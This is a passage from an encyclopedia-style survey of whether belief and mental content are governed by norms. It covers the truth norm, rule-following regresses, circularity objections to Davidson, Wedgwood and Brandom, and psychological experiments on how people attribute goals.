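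Wedgwood replied to Bykvist and Hattiangadi in *The Right Thing to Believe* (2013), where he also extended his norm to partial beliefs, such as being fairly confident that it will rain. One simple way to avoid the puzzle is to apply the standard only to beliefs people actually hold. Anyone who believed the blind-spot sentence would have an incorrect belief, and nobody would be at fault for not believing it. But the norm then becomes a standard for assessing beliefs, like Jarvis's standard for maps, and no longer implies that Ana ought to do anything.

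### Whether the norm can guide anyone

Glüer and Wikforss raised a different objection in 2009. Suppose Ana wants to follow the rule that she may believe it will rain only if it will. To apply the rule, she has to settle whether it will rain. But once she has settled that, she already has a belief about it, so the rule can't guide her in forming it. She would also conclude that the rule allowed whatever she had decided, even if she had taken her answer from a horoscope.

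Steglich-Petersen replied in 2010 that this confuses what makes a belief correct with the state of mind a person must be in to apply the norm. He also argued that the truth norm must give some guidance because it conflicts with other norms that clearly do. Someone who followed the rule "Believe whatever cheers you up" would form very different beliefs from someone trying to believe only truths.

Papineau explains how the truth norm could guide belief. Ana can't apply the norm directly to decide what to believe about the weather, but it supports more specific rules, such as believing only expert informants or considering the alternatives first. Before she makes up her mind, she can check whether she has followed these rules. Boghossian similarly held that people follow the truth norm by following rules of rationality.

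This answers the objection but gives normativists no advantage over their opponents, because Ana would get the same advice if she simply wanted to be right about the weather.

### Papineau's case against norms of belief

In 1999 Papineau argued that the contents of beliefs don't depend on norms. In 2013 he examined the claim that norms make belief the *attitude* it is. He still traced every duty to seek the truth to other kinds of value, and remarked that the duty to drive carefully doesn't show that there is a special "automotive" kind of norm.

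We call beliefs "justified" or "unjustified" even when nothing depends on them. Papineau compares this with how we assess chess moves. Suppose you don't care who wins, and winning would badly upset your opponent. Moving your queen may still be your best move, but it doesn't follow that you *ought* to make it. He thinks that calling a belief unjustified similarly presupposes that avoiding error matters, which is usually but not always true.

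He also asks how a special norm of belief would combine with other norms. In his example, John has an untreatable cancer but feels well, and he avoids a test that would reveal it. If avoiding distress gives John a reason not to take the test, while the truth norm gives him a reason to take it, how bad would his mistake have to be to outweigh his peace of mind? In a 2026 chapter, Wedgwood treats dilemmas as conflicts between values, and a normativist could describe John's situation that way. Papineau would reply that, once we set aside morality and John's own interests, it is hard to see what could make one false belief worse than another.

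A normativist may answer that without a truth norm there would be no beliefs to value. Papineau, however, imagines a community of "schmelievers" (unrelated to Fodor and Lepore's "shmeliefs"). Schmelievers form mental states in response to perception, and these states track the truth and guide action just as beliefs do, but schmelievers recognise no general requirement to avoid error. They try to avoid mistakes that would do harm, but Papineau thinks a schmeliever who is mistaken about the number of blades of grass on a lawn has done nothing wrong.

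He grants that human beings may be unable to ignore a rule like "Match your beliefs to your evidence". But being unable to do otherwise doesn't make something obligatory. You can't help blinking when an object flies towards your eyes, but if you could safely win a large bet by not blinking, you surely wouldn't be obliged to blink.

Normativists can object that the schmelievers simply have beliefs, and that the truth norm applies to them whether or not they recognise it. This reply is consistent, but it assumes the norm that Papineau asks normativists to defend. His argument shows that we can explain most of what we say about good and bad beliefs without such a norm. That doesn't prove there is no norm, but it means they need other evidence for it. Davidson also ended up on Papineau's side, at least about truth. Engel quotes him as writing in 1998, "We do not aim at truth but at honest justification."

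### Reasons to believe that aren't evidence

Other philosophers think belief is subject to too many standards for truth to be the essential one. A woman trying to quit smoking knows that most people fail, but she has a practical reason to believe she will succeed, because believing it makes success more likely. There may also be moral reasons against some beliefs. Suppose nearly all the black people at a reception are waiters, and a white guest concludes that the black man beside him is one. The white guest has some evidence, but if the man is another guest, he may reasonably feel wronged by the belief itself.

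In *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, Shah (2006) uses transparency to argue that only evidence can be a reason for belief. When the smoker asks whether to believe that she will succeed, she finds herself asking whether she will succeed. The benefits of believing it don't help her answer that question, so they can't be the reasons for which she believes it. They may still be reasons to do something else, such as spend time with people who have quit smoking.

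The moral example is harder for Shah, because the objection isn't about the belief's effects. Perhaps the guest should have wanted better evidence before making up his mind, given what was at stake for the other man. If so, evidence would still settle what to believe, but morality would help settle how much evidence is enough.

Even if there are practical and moral reasons for belief, the truth norm could be one norm among several, and a norm can apply to someone even when other considerations outweigh it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers conclude that standards of correctness for belief don't tell us what we "just plain ought" to believe. If they are right, having an incorrect belief would be like making a weak move in chess, as Papineau thinks it is.

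### Whether desires can be mistaken

Ana's desire to stay dry isn't mistaken just because she gets wet. If desires can be correct or incorrect, the standard must be something other than truth. Whether such a standard exists determines whether a person's goals can be wrong, or only her beliefs about how to reach them.

Philosophers who follow Hume think desires have no built-in standard of correctness. Esterhazy (2013) explains in *Reasons for Action* that, for them, reason can't criticise an end unless it results from a mistake about causes or means. If Ana wants to stay dry because she thinks rain is poisonous, we can correct her, but if she just wants to stay dry, there is nothing to correct. Esterhazy borrows Peter Railton's term "low-brow" for this view, on which a person can want something without seeing anything good in it.

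He objects that a low-brow desire couldn't make an action reasonable. Warren Quinn's well-known example of a man who turns on every radio he sees helps to show why. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, or to break the silence. He has a strong disposition, but it doesn't show why turning on radios seems worth doing. If Ana's desire to stay dry were like that, it wouldn't show that taking an umbrella was sensible.

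This supports the old doctrine of the guise of the good, which holds that people see whatever they want or intentionally do as good in some way. Belief presents its content as true and is correct if the content is true. The doctrine suggests that desire may likewise present its object as good and be correct if the object is good. Davidson's interpreter, who tries to find the other person "a lover of the good", would then be looking for correct desires as well as correct beliefs.

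There are several reasons to doubt the parallel:

- People seem to want things they see nothing good in. A jealous man may want to smash his brother's guitar because it would be a rotten thing to do. One can say that he sees revenge as good, but if "good" covers that, it is hard to think of a desire that the doctrine would rule out.
- Babies want milk, and it is doubtful that they think of it as good. Esterhazy replies that someone can act with a view to the good without reflecting on it.
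- To want something is to treat it as something "to be made true", in Shah and Velleman's phrase. This is different from judging that it would be good if it were true.
- The mistake may belong to another state. If Ana wants a cigarette because she thinks it will calm her, and it won't, then what is wrong is her belief about cigarettes.

Davidson's "pro-attitudes" include urges, moral views, economic prejudices and aesthetic principles, and this variety makes a single standard for all of them less likely. A moral view might well be mistaken, but it is much less clear that an urge could be. Biology doesn't provide such a standard either. Papineau thinks desires evolved to bring about particular results, but this doesn't make the results good.

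Coherence is also a poor standard for desires. Ana can want to spend Saturday at the coast and also want to spend it with her mother, who lives inland. She can't satisfy both desires, but there is nothing wrong with having both.

### What intentions answer to

But Ana can't reasonably *intend* to spend all of Saturday in both places if she knows it's impossible. She also can't reasonably intend to reach the coast while refusing to do anything that would get her there. And if she thinks it would be best to visit her mother but sets off for the coast anyway, her intention conflicts with her own judgement. Davidson discussed such cases in 1970 as weakness of will, and held that a rational person acts on what she judges best given all her reasons. So coherence with other attitudes is a plausible standard for intentions.

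Rationality can't be the only standard for intentions if they can be mistaken in the way beliefs can, since a burglar may have a flawless plan and still be wrong to intend the burglary. Esterhazy notes that principles of rationality sometimes seem to imply false conclusions about people's reasons. If the burglar intends to get into a house and has to break a window to do it, it seems to follow that he ought to break the window. A wide-scope principle avoids this conclusion because he could also satisfy it by giving up the burglary. But Esterhazy adds that it is still hard to say what reason we have to be rational.

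Goodness is a more plausible standard for intentions than for desires. Davidson argued in 1978 that to intend something is to judge, without qualification, that doing it is desirable. If so, an intention is incorrect when the action isn't desirable. An intention could also be reasonable but incorrect, as a belief can be reasonable but false. If Ana decides to catch the 8.10 train, which has always been reliable, and it breaks down in a tunnel, her decision was reasonable but turned out wrong.

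Intentions even show something like transparency. To decide whether to intend something, you have to consider whether to do it, just as you have to consider whether something is true in order to decide whether to believe it. Gregory Kavka's 1983 example illustrates this. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a mild poison tomorrow afternoon. You will have the money before it is time to drink, and you needn't drink to keep it. You would clearly benefit from having the intention, but most people think they couldn't form it, because they know that by tomorrow afternoon they would have no reason to drink.

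But whether to do something is a practical question, and knowing what is good may not answer it. If Ana knows that two trains are equally convenient, she still has to pick one. She can also conclude that it would be best to see the dentist and fail to make an appointment. So a norm for intention would probably permit her to intend something only if it is good enough. The argument that transparency *requires* a norm is no stronger for intention than it was for belief.

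### Boghossian's step from belief to content

If belief has a norm and desire has a different one or none, norms seem to belong to attitudes and not to their contents. Boghossian nevertheless tried in 2003 to derive a norm for content from the norm for belief. He argued that if nobody can understand content without understanding belief, and nobody can understand belief without understanding that beliefs ought to be true, then understanding content involves understanding a norm.

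The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the evidence about children against Boghossian's claim that the concept of belief comes before the concept of desire. It adds that each concept may depend on the other, in which case neither comes first. It also points out that understanding belief requires the idea of *taking an attitude* to a content, which goes beyond the idea of a content. Boghossian would also have to say that philosophers who reject his conclusion either don't understand what content is or mean something different by the word. That is hard to believe of people who have spent decades writing about it.

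A normativist could drop the claim about understanding and argue that content itself depends on belief. On some theories, a state's content depends on its role in reasoning, including the reasoning that leads to beliefs. If the truth norm is part of what belief is, content may be normative too. But Dretske and Fodor also connected content with belief, through the information that beliefs carry, and they explained belief without norms. So besides connecting content with belief, the normativist would have to show that the truth norm itself helps determine what a belief is about.

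Others look for norms in a thinker's use of her concepts. Tyler Burge's work (1979) suggests that the person who takes "arcane" to mean ancient may be misusing a concept after all. If she means to use the word as other English speakers do, she has the concept arcane but grasps it imperfectly. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that this depends on her willingness to defer to other speakers. A person who deferred to nobody would still have concepts, as do the experts to whom everyone else defers. So Burge's example shows at most that some thinkers have taken on a standard for using their concepts, not that a thought needs such a standard to have content.

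## Whether the normative account is circular, 2009 onward

Some normativists hold that no thought could have content unless norms were already in force. Critics reply that this is circular, because only a creature that already has thoughts can use a norm.

The charge of circularity takes several forms, and an answer to one may not help with the others. One is that following a rule seems to require thoughts about the rule. Another is that Davidson explained attitudes by appeal to interpretation, although interpreting someone involves having attitudes. A third is that Wedgwood explains thought by norms, but explains thoughts about norms by their role in thinking.

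### Regress or an idle label

Ana follows a rule when she stops her car at a red light. She isn't following one when she walks down a corridor by putting one foot in front of the other, even though a rule telling people to do this would fit her behaviour perfectly. In *Against Content Normativity*, Glüer and Wikforss argue that anyone who thinks that rules give thoughts their content faces a "dilemma of regress and idleness". Either an infinite series of rules is needed before anyone can think, or the word "rule" explains nothing.

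The regress begins with a natural account of why Ana stops at the light. She accepts the rule about red lights, and it is part of her reason for stopping. Glüer and Wikforss (2009), in *Es braucht die Regel nicht*, whose title means "The rule is not needed", hold that something like this is true in every uncontroversial case of following a rule. Suppose that people also form beliefs by following a rule, such as the rule that they should believe what is true. Swindlehurst (2023), in *Blind Rule-Following and the Regress of Motivations*, sets out the reasoning that this would require. When Ana hears the forecast, she would have to think, though perhaps not consciously:

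1. I want to believe what the rule requires.
2. The rule requires me to believe that it will rain.
3. So I want to believe that it will rain.

The second step is itself a belief. If nothing counts as a belief unless the thinker forms it by following the rule, Ana must have followed the rule in forming this one too. She then needs a further belief, that the rule requires her to believe that the rule requires her to believe that it will rain. That belief needs another behind it, and so on, so she can never form any of them. (This is a different objection from the one that the truth norm comes too late to guide anybody.)

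The model of reasoning comes from *Rules of meaning and practical reasoning* (1999), in which Glüer and Pagin argued that no rule of language can both determine what words mean and guide speakers in using them.

That regress concerns what makes a state a belief, while another concerns the state's content. If Ana's state gets its content from her following a rule, and she can follow a rule only by accepting it, then her acceptance is a second state with content. For that state to have its content, she must follow a second rule, which she must also accept, and so on.

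A normativist could stop both regresses by saying that a thinker can follow a rule without having any attitude towards it. But then it is hard to see how Ana's thinking differs from her walking down the corridor. Quine raised this problem about language in 1935. People can't have adopted the first rules of language by stating them, since stating them would have required a language. The rules would have to be implicit in what speakers do, and Quine feared that this would reduce the notion of a linguistic rule to "an idle label".

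### The Tortoise and the email

This regress resembles one in a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which Achilles tries to make a Tortoise draw a conclusion. Suppose the Tortoise accepts that it is raining and that, if it is raining, the streets are wet, but doesn't yet accept that the streets are wet. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if both of those things are true, the streets are wet. The Tortoise accepts this too and still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on without end. Philosophers disagree about what Carroll meant to show. The usual moral is that inferring can't consist only in accepting more premises, and that at some point a thinker has to draw the conclusion without adding another.

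In *Epistemic Rules* (2008), Boghossian developed a similar difficulty about following any rule. Suppose Ana follows the rule to answer every email as soon as it arrives, and an email arrives. She seems to need an inference to get from the general rule to answering this particular email. If inferring is itself following a rule, she has to apply that rule to this case, which takes another inference.

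Boghossian tried to avoid the problem by denying that, in the most basic cases, accepting a rule is a state with a general content. But he thought Kripke's objections also ruled out the obvious alternative, that accepting a rule is a disposition, so it became unclear how anyone can follow a rule.

Glüer and Wikforss think this trouble is avoidable, because they see no reason to believe that inferring involves following a rule. Someone who believes that all ravens are black and that Bertha is a raven has a good general reason to believe that Bertha is black, and she needn't accept a rule as well.

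This is a plausible way to rescue the email example, but normativists who think that we form all our beliefs by following rules can't use it. If people can infer without following a rule, they can form beliefs by inference without following one.

### Rules that nobody follows

In *Rules Regresses*, Wieland (2011) calls the situation "slightly more complicated" than a dilemma. One complication is that a rule can be in force without anyone following it on a given occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways this can happen. Hockey players accept the rule against spearing even when they break it, and a country's laws apply even to citizens who don't accept them. Ulf Hlobil (2015) and Eric Tracy (2020) argue that the rules of thought could be in force without guiding every thought that falls under them.

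If the rules of thought are like those of hockey, thinkers must at least accept them. But acceptance seems to be a state with a content, so it must also be subject to a rule, which the thinker would have to accept in turn, and so on. To avoid this regress, the normativist has to say that the thinker didn't form the state of acceptance by following a rule. The encyclopedia points out that each time a thinker does follow a rule, there must then be another rule that applies to one of her states but couldn't have guided her in forming it. This is a surprising consequence for someone who thinks that belief is essentially subject to rules that can guide us.

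The comparison with laws is more promising because it makes the rules independent of what the thinker accepts. Ana's belief could be subject to the truth norm the way her car is subject to a speed limit she has never heard of, and there would be no regress.

But a speed limit is in force because legislators, police and courts with beliefs and intentions passed it and enforce it. Nobody enacted rules of thought for the first thinkers, so the normativist needs another account of what put those rules in force. Selected functions could do this without depending on anyone's attitudes, but they don't seem to give anyone a reason to comply. The normativist could also hold that certain norms apply to certain states and that nothing further explains why. This isn't circular, but someone who had hoped that norms would make content less mysterious may feel that it only replaces a mystery about content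 with one about norms.

### Following a rule blindly

Others want to keep the idea that thinkers follow rules but make following them less demanding. They draw on Wittgenstein's remark "I obey the rule blindly". Crispin Wright interpreted this in 2007 as meaning that, in the most basic cases, people follow rules without having a reason. He said that nothing really guides us in such cases. Glüer and Wikforss ask why we should then call these cases of following a rule. Wright doesn't think a substantive answer is possible. Glüer and Wikforss find this unsatisfactory, especially since thought and language are the cases in dispute.

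Swindlehurst prefers a reading that he finds in McDowell and Alex Miller, on which "blind" means only that the person doesn't have to interpret the rule. Wittgenstein's example was a signpost. Someone who has learned to go by signposts sees one and turns left. She doesn't consult a second rule about how to read the arrow, and if we ask why she took it to mean left, she can only say that this is what people do. But she accepts the practice and turns left because of the sign, unlike a ball rolling downhill. Similarly, according to Swindlehurst, native speakers accept the grammar of their language without thinking about its rules when they conjugate a verb.

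On this account, Ana's upbringing has taught her to form beliefs in accordance with the rule. When she hears the forecast, she comes to think that the rule requires her to expect rain, and she expects it. She has no justification for thinking that the rule requires this, and Swindlehurst says she needs none. He accepts that this conflicts with the view, held by many philosophers, that a person who makes an inference must take her premises to support her conclusion, and he advises normativists to reject that view.

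The difficulty with this answer is that Ana's thought about what the rule requires is still a belief. If she formed it by applying the rule, the next step of the regress seems to follow. If training alone produced it, she has a belief that she didn't form by following the rule, which the normativist said was impossible. Swindlehurst could reply that reacting as one was trained to *is* following the rule, provided one accepts the rule. That may be enough to support the claim that norms make belief the attitude it is.

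It isn't enough to support the claim that norms give states their content. On his view, accepting a rule is an intentional state whose content includes the rule. Even if Ana moves smoothly from accepting the rule to forming a belief, something has to explain how her acceptance came to be about that rule.

### Ginsborg's primitive "ought"

Hannah Ginsborg tries to find a normative attitude so basic that a creature could have it before it grasped any rule, concept or meaning. Her theory, which she has developed since 2011, is about words. Suppose a toddler and a parrot are both disposed to say "rain" when it rains. Ginsborg thinks the toddler also has a sense that saying it then is appropriate, without being able to say what makes it so.

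According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a word has a particular meaning for a speaker if and only if two conditions hold:

- the speaker is disposed to use the word in a certain way;
- the speaker is disposed to regard the uses she is disposed to make as appropriate.

The disposition to use the word determines which meaning it has, and the sense of appropriateness makes it meaningful rather than mere noise. Ginsborg's "ought" doesn't guide speakers or justify what they say. It isn't the same as truth either, since she wants to use it to explain how a word can be true of anything. If the toddler says "rain" on a dry afternoon, she has done something she was disposed neither to do nor to regard as appropriate. Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make it a mistake.

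Ginsborg's proposal avoids the regress of rules because the toddler doesn't need to accept a rule. Miller objects that we can't make sense of her regarding a use as appropriate unless she already takes the word to have a meaning, or to be subject to some standard of correctness. If he is right, the attitude that is supposed to explain meaning already depends on it. Olivia Sultanescu raises a different problem. A good answer to Kripke's sceptic must make the correctness of a use independent of the speaker's perspective, but it must also give the speaker a perspective on that use, or else the use would be arbitrary. Sultanescu argues that Ginsborg's theory gives the speaker a perspective but doesn't make correctness independent of it, and that changing the theory to make correctness independent takes the perspective away.

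Extending the theory from words to thoughts is harder still. If the toddler's sense of appropriateness represents her utterance as appropriate, it has content, and Ginsborg needs to explain where that content comes from. If it has no content, it may be only a feeling of ease, which the parrot could also have. Ginsborg needs something between the two, and her critics doubt that it exists.

### Who interprets the interpreter?

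Davidson's position doesn't require people to follow rules, so the regress of rules doesn't affect it. But he held that having attitudes consists in being interpretable. Ana has to observe the farmer and form beliefs about what "dorvu" means before she can interpret him. If the farmer had beliefs only because Ana interpreted him, she would need an interpreter of her own, who would need another.

That version is easy to answer, because no actual interpreter has to come first. Salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and the farmer can be interpretable even if no stranger ever visits his valley. Davidson also had in mind an interpreter better placed than Ana. In 1983 he wrote that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes. That covers cases where neighbours misunderstand the speaker or nobody collected the evidence.

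The ideal interpreter must start from facts other than the farmer's beliefs, because if her information included them, it would be trivial that she could find out what they are. We also need to say what makes her conclusions correct. If they are correct because they match what the farmer really believes, the account amounts only to the claim that he believes whatever someone could correctly take him to believe, which a philosopher of any school could accept.

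To avoid this, an interpretivist can say that an interpretation is correct if it makes the best overall sense of the farmer's behaviour in his surroundings. The account then needs no interpreter, because the farmer's attitudes depend on which assignment of beliefs and desires fits best, whether or not anybody works it out. David Lewis took this approach in 1974 when he asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes and wants. He used the task of interpreting Karl only to make the question vivid.

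Davidson couldn't adopt this solution without changing his starting point. His interpreter begins by noting which sentences the farmer holds true, and holding a sentence true is already an attitude. This would be a problem if Davidson were trying to say what attitudes are without mentioning any, but not if he only wanted to explain how we get from a simple attitude to detailed beliefs and meanings.

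Whether the account is circular also depends on how it explains "best". If the standards for a good interpretation fit on a list, we can state them without mentioning anyone's judgement, and the account isn't circular. But a functionalist like Loar could then use the same list. If McDowell is right that no list captures what rationality requires, we may be able to explain what counts as the best interpretation only by describing what a sensible interpreter would find reasonable, and the account would again depend on the interpreter's attitudes. The interpretivist could insist that one interpretation really is the best even though nobody can say exactly why. That isn't circular, but it leaves an important part of the theory unstated.

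### Wedgwood and the concept of "ought"

Wedgwood's account appears circular even though it does not appeal to rule-followers or interpreters. He defines concepts partly by which uses of them are rational, and he treats rationality as normative, so he needs norms to explain what it is to have a thought. But he also explains thoughts about norms by the part they play in reasoning. *The Nature of Normativity* (2007) proposes, roughly, that someone has the concept *ought* if her judgements about what she ought to do commit her to planning accordingly. For example, if Ana judges that she ought to take her umbrella, it would be irrational for her not to plan to take it.

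Wedgwood uses norms to explain the contents of all thoughts, including thoughts about norms. This would be circular if norms existed only because people had thoughts about them, but he doesn't think they do. On his view, it can be irrational for Ana to leave her umbrella at home even if nobody has ever thought about rationality. He applies his general theory to *ought* as he does to other concepts, much as a linguist can use a theory of grammar to explain the grammar of sentences about grammar.

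Wedgwood's account does become circular if we ask what norms are. He doesn't think we can define them in non-normative terms. If we can only describe how they bear on what thinkers should believe and plan, we are explaining norms in terms of thinkers, when the account already explains thinkers in terms of norms.

Whether this is a fault depends on what he is trying to do. A reductive definition explains something entirely in other terms, so it fails if it is circular. Someone who doesn't know what buying is learns little from being told that a buyer is a person who deals with a seller and a seller is a person who deals with a buyer. But nobody can buy unless somebody sells, and an economist can say a great deal about how buying and selling depend on each other.

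Glüer and Wikforss point out that giving up on reduction doesn't make every circular account acceptable. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, two interpreters of Wittgenstein, wanted to trace the connections between concepts without reducing some to others. Glüer and Wikforss reply that a regress of rules is just as bad for this project as for a reductive one, because nobody could follow a rule without already having followed infinitely many.

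Two things that depend on each other can still arise together, as two playing cards can be set up leaning against each other though neither would stand alone. But if each needs the other to come first, neither can arise, as when two people each refuse to go through a door before the other. The regress of rules is of this second kind. Wedgwood's circle seems closer to the first, since he can say that creatures came to have thoughts and to be subject to norms of rationality at the same time.

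That protects Wedgwood from the charge of circularity, but gives us no reason to accept his view. Dretske and Papineau think they can explain thought without norms, and if either of them succeeds, thought and norms don't depend on each other in the way Wedgwood supposes.

### Norms all the way down

Robert Brandom openly accepts that his account is circular. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he explains the contents of thoughts and sentences by the norms of a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. When Ana says that it will rain, she takes on a commitment. Others may ask her to justify it and may hold her to its consequences, such as that the streets will be wet. The claim gets its content from what commits or entitles someone to it and what else it commits her to. Brandom includes inferences like the one from rain to wet streets, since we would learn nothing about rain in particular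 from the inferences of formal logic alone.

Brandom wants to avoid the regress of rules, so he starts with a practice in which people treat one another's moves as correct or incorrect. The norms are implicit in this practice, and people don't have to accept explicit rules first. But if a move were correct just because people treated it as correct, a whole community could never be wrong. Brandom therefore says that a claim is correct if it is *correctly* treated as correct, and concludes that it is "norms all the way down". If Ana's sister accepts what Ana says, her acceptance can also be assessed, and so can anyone's assessment of it.

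The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. Some critics doubt that he can explain how a claim can be true regardless of what anyone thinks. Gideon Rosen and Anandi Hattiangadi object that he says nothing informative about how people create norms. He also needs to explain how creating a norm differs from merely acting in accordance with one. If every norm gets its force from a practice to which further norms already apply, a regress of implicit norms may replace the regress of explicit ones.

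How serious this is depends on how we read Brandom. If he means that people *bring norms into being* by treating moves as correct, and that they can do so only if norms already apply to that treatment, then no norm could have been the first, and no one could have started thinking. If he means only that we can't say what correctness is without using some normative word, then all the norms of a practice could come into force together, like the cards, and the circle would be harmless. The encyclopedia suggests that the regress might not be vicious if Brandom, like Gibbard, is an expressivist and isn't trying to say what correctness consists in.

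On this harmless reading, Brandom gives up an ambition that made content-determining norms attractive. If we ask how norms could be in force before there were any contentful thoughts, he can answer that they weren't, because norms and thoughts arrived together. But if we describe the participants in the earliest practices without normative words, we can say only that they reacted to one another in regular ways. Brandom says that some of these reactions amounted to treating other reactions as correct. A critic can repeat Quine's question of 1935 and ask what makes this more than a label for the regularity, and Brandom can answer only in more normative terms.

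## What experiments show about how people attribute attitudes

Davidson's and McDowell's claims were partly about what people do. If Ana's neighbour can find out what she believes only by asking what it would be reasonable for her to believe, psychologists should be able to detect the neighbour doing this. But most of the psychologists' results could mean either that people hold one another to a standard of rationality or that they just expect others to behave efficiently, much as they expect a dropped cup to fall.

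### Infants and the needless jump

To study what a baby thinks a moving circle is trying to do, experimenters measure how long she looks at it. They show her the same scene until she loses interest, then show her new ones. If she looks longer at one new scene than at another, they infer that it surprised her more.

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues used this method in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995) to argue that one-year-olds already take Dennett's intentional stance towards things that behave rationally. Premack and Premack give a simplified account of the experiment in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal* (1997). One group of infants watched a small circle jump over a barrier and touch a large circle. The other group saw the same jump, but with no barrier. Then both groups watched scenes without a barrier, in which the small circle either went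 straight to the large one or jumped as before. The infants who had seen the barrier looked longer at the jump, although it was the movement they were used to. The other infants looked equally long at both scenes.

According to Gergely and colleagues, the infants in the barrier group saw the circle as taking the shortest available path to its goal. With the barrier gone, the shortest path was a straight line, so the jump surprised them. In the other group, the circle had wasted effort from the start, so those infants didn't treat it as rational and had no expectations about it.

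If infants had simply learned what the circle usually does, both groups would have expected another jump, but neither did. The infants in the barrier group were relying on an assumption about how things with goals reach those goals.

Premack and Premack accept the result but think it has nothing to do with rationality. In their view, infants attribute a goal to the circle and expect anything with a goal to adjust its movements when its surroundings change. For example, people who have watched a rat swim through a flooded maze to its target won't be surprised if it runs there once the water is drained. Premack and Premack call this ability to adjust one's movements "motor competence". They also object that if infants could attribute intentions only to rational agents, there could be no irrational agents with intentions. Davidson faced a similar objection, and this one can be answered in the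 same way, since an infant might require only that an agent be efficient most of the time.

*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes similar results with nine-month-olds but interprets them more cautiously. One can explain why a chicken crossed the road by saying "To get to the other side" or "It wanted to be on the other side". The paper credits infants only with the first kind of explanation, which connects an action with a goal without mentioning anything mental. In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003) also thinks young infants reason about goals in a sophisticated way, though he notes that several theorists trace this to cues in how things move.

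So the experiments may not be about attitudes. Even if they are, looking time measures surprise, and surprise doesn't show that the infant is applying a norm. Ana would stare at a ball that rolled uphill without thinking the ball had done anything wrong. An infant may likewise stare at the needless jump because she didn't expect it, not because she thinks the circle ought to have gone straight. The results fit Davidson's view that we find minds where we find rational patterns, but they fit equally well with the idea that infants rely on a useful generalisation about how things with goals move.

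### Working backwards from a path

Adults can say what they think, so psychologists can compare their judgements with a precise theory. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from the idea that observers have a rough model of how an agent plans. Given a goal and some obstacles, the model predicts which routes the agent is likely to take. Observers then use the model in reverse to infer the goal from the route.

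Suppose Ana's neighbour watches her set off across a park and thinks she is equally likely to be going to the café or the bus stop. There is a wall in her way with a gap in it, but she walks round the end.

| If Ana is going to | Distance round the end | Distance through the gap | Chance that she goes round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The café | 50 metres | 60 metres | 73% |
| The bus stop | 60 metres | 40 metres | 12% |

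The last column assumes that Ana usually takes the shorter route but not always. Each extra 10 metres makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. (Baker and colleagues apply a rule of this kind to each step and not to whole routes.) Bayes's rule tells the neighbour how to combine these figures with what she thought beforehand. Write P(café | round) for the probability that Ana is going to the café, given that she went round:

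P(café | round) = P(round | café) × P(café) ÷ [P(round | café) × P(café) + P(round | bus) × P(bus)]

= (0.73 × 0.5) ÷ (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5)

= 0.86

With even starting odds, the neighbour should now be 86 per cent confident that Ana is going to the café, because someone heading for the bus stop would probably have used the gap. If Ana catches a bus on four days out of five, the neighbour should start with a 20 per cent probability for the café, and the same walk raises it only to about 60 per cent. The figure also depends on how much Ana wanders. If a route becomes 2.7 times less likely with every extra 20 metres, rather than every 10, the 86 per cent falls to 70.

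Baker and colleagues ran three experiments with animated mazes of this kind, telling participants they were watching intelligent aliens. In one, 16 people judged which of three marked places an alien was heading for. In another, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the last, 23 people saw an alien's past routes and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table shows how closely four models matched the participants' average answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

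| What the model assumes | Present goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alien has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may stop somewhere on the way to its goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is heading for whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The model in the bottom row is a crude rule of thumb that considers only the alien's latest step. It did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments, so for most of these judgements people may not have needed to think about planning at all. But it can't explain their judgements about certain paths. When an alien had gone round a wall instead of through a gap, and its next step suited two goals equally well, participants rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other. Like Ana's neighbour, they took account of a route that the alien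 could have used and didn't.

These results are good evidence that people expect agents to choose fairly efficient routes. They are weaker evidence about attitudes, because the models don't represent beliefs separately and instead assume that the alien knows where everything is. The participants had also heard in advance that the aliens were intelligent, so the experiments don't show what would lead someone to treat a moving dot as an agent.

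Baker and colleagues call the mathematics of planning "normative" because it specifies the best plan for an agent with given goals and costs. But an observer can use it to predict what people will do without thinking that they ought to do it, just as Schroeder's anthropologist used a dress code. Bayes's rule doesn't require agents to be efficient. If Ana belonged to a population that preferred longer routes as strongly as we prefer shorter ones, a neighbour who saw her go round the wall should assign only a 23 per cent probability to the café being her goal, and the calculation would work as well as before. McDowell could reply that the neighbour could predict these people without understanding them, but we can't tell prediction from understanding when participants only rate goals and routes.

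Dennett worried that any fixed allowance for irrationality would be arbitrary, and these observers don't seem to use a fixed one. In the experiment about earlier goals, the models matched people's answers best when the aliens were assumed to be more erratic than in the experiment about present goals, possibly because the instructions said scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". We would expect this flexibility if people use a generalisation and adjust it to the evidence. But someone could also hold a fixed ideal of rationality and change her mind about how closely a particular agent meets it.

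Liu and Spelke (2017) cite evidence that by the age of five, children work out what others believe and want by assuming that people plan their actions to get the greatest utility. Davidson measured his gamblers' utilities in a similar way. But Liu and Spelke regard the origin of this ability as an open question, and children can assume that people maximise utility without thinking that anyone is obliged to.

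### The chairman who didn't care

One well-known result is harder to explain by efficiency. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave short stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one version, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the program and the environment is harmed. The other version is the same, except that the program helps the environment.

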